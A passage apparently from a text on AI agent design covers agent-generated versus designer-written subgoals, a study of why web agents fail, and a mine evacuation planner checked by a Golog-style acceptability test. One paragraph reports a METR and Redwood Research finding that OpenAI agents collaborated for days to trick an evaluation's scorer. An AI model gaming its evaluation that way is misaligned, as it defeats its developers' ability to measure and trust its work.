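The model's subgoals were much harder to interpret, and it wasn't clear how they should guide an agent towards the item, but they still gave the agent enough structure to learn from. So an agent may do nearly as well with its own subgoals as with a designer's, though the designer would be able to check much less. TextCraft is simple enough for people to write good subgoals by hand, and the difference in performance could be larger or smaller in a more complicated environment.

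Good subgoals don't guarantee success either, because the agent may fail to carry them out. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) separates planning from execution by giving web agents subgoals written by people. If an agent still fails, its own planning can't be the cause. The study measures how many individual subgoals the agent completes, how often it completes all of them, how many actions it takes and whether it fulfils the original instruction. Language models judge both the subgoals and the final result, so the scores also depend on how accurately they judge.

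Neither comparison tests whether the agent's developers would accept its subgoals. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes an August 2026 report by the AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research. The report describes OpenAI agents that worked together for days to trick an evaluation's scorer, a subgoal their developers had not allowed.

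### The pump's share of the reasoning

The designer has little need to leave any reasoning about the pump and the alarm to run time, because the right response to each combination of signals is always the same and the controller has only seconds to give it.

The way out of the mine is a better candidate for the agent's own reasoning, since tunnels close and miners work in different places from day to day. Suppose a planner can find routes that get the last miner out in 15 minutes instead of 20, and loudspeakers can announce them. It is safer for the controller to sound the alarm at once and announce the routes when they are ready than to delay the alarm until the planner finishes, because a slow planner would then delay the evacuation.

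A mistaken planner could still endanger a miner. By the earlier figures, the last miner is out after at most 21 minutes and 40 seconds, and the mine takes at least 24 minutes to flood, which leaves a margin of 2 minutes and 20 seconds. If the planner sends that miner into a tunnel that turns out to be blocked after a 70-second walk, the round trip uses up the whole margin. Without the planner, the miner would have taken the usual way out and been safe.

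The designer can borrow Golog's test of acceptability. The planner may announce a route only if it takes no more than 20 minutes and somebody has walked it that day and found it open. Otherwise, the miners take the usual way out. A tunnel can still collapse after the morning's inspection, so the designer has to add to K the belief that an inspected route stays open until the end of the day.
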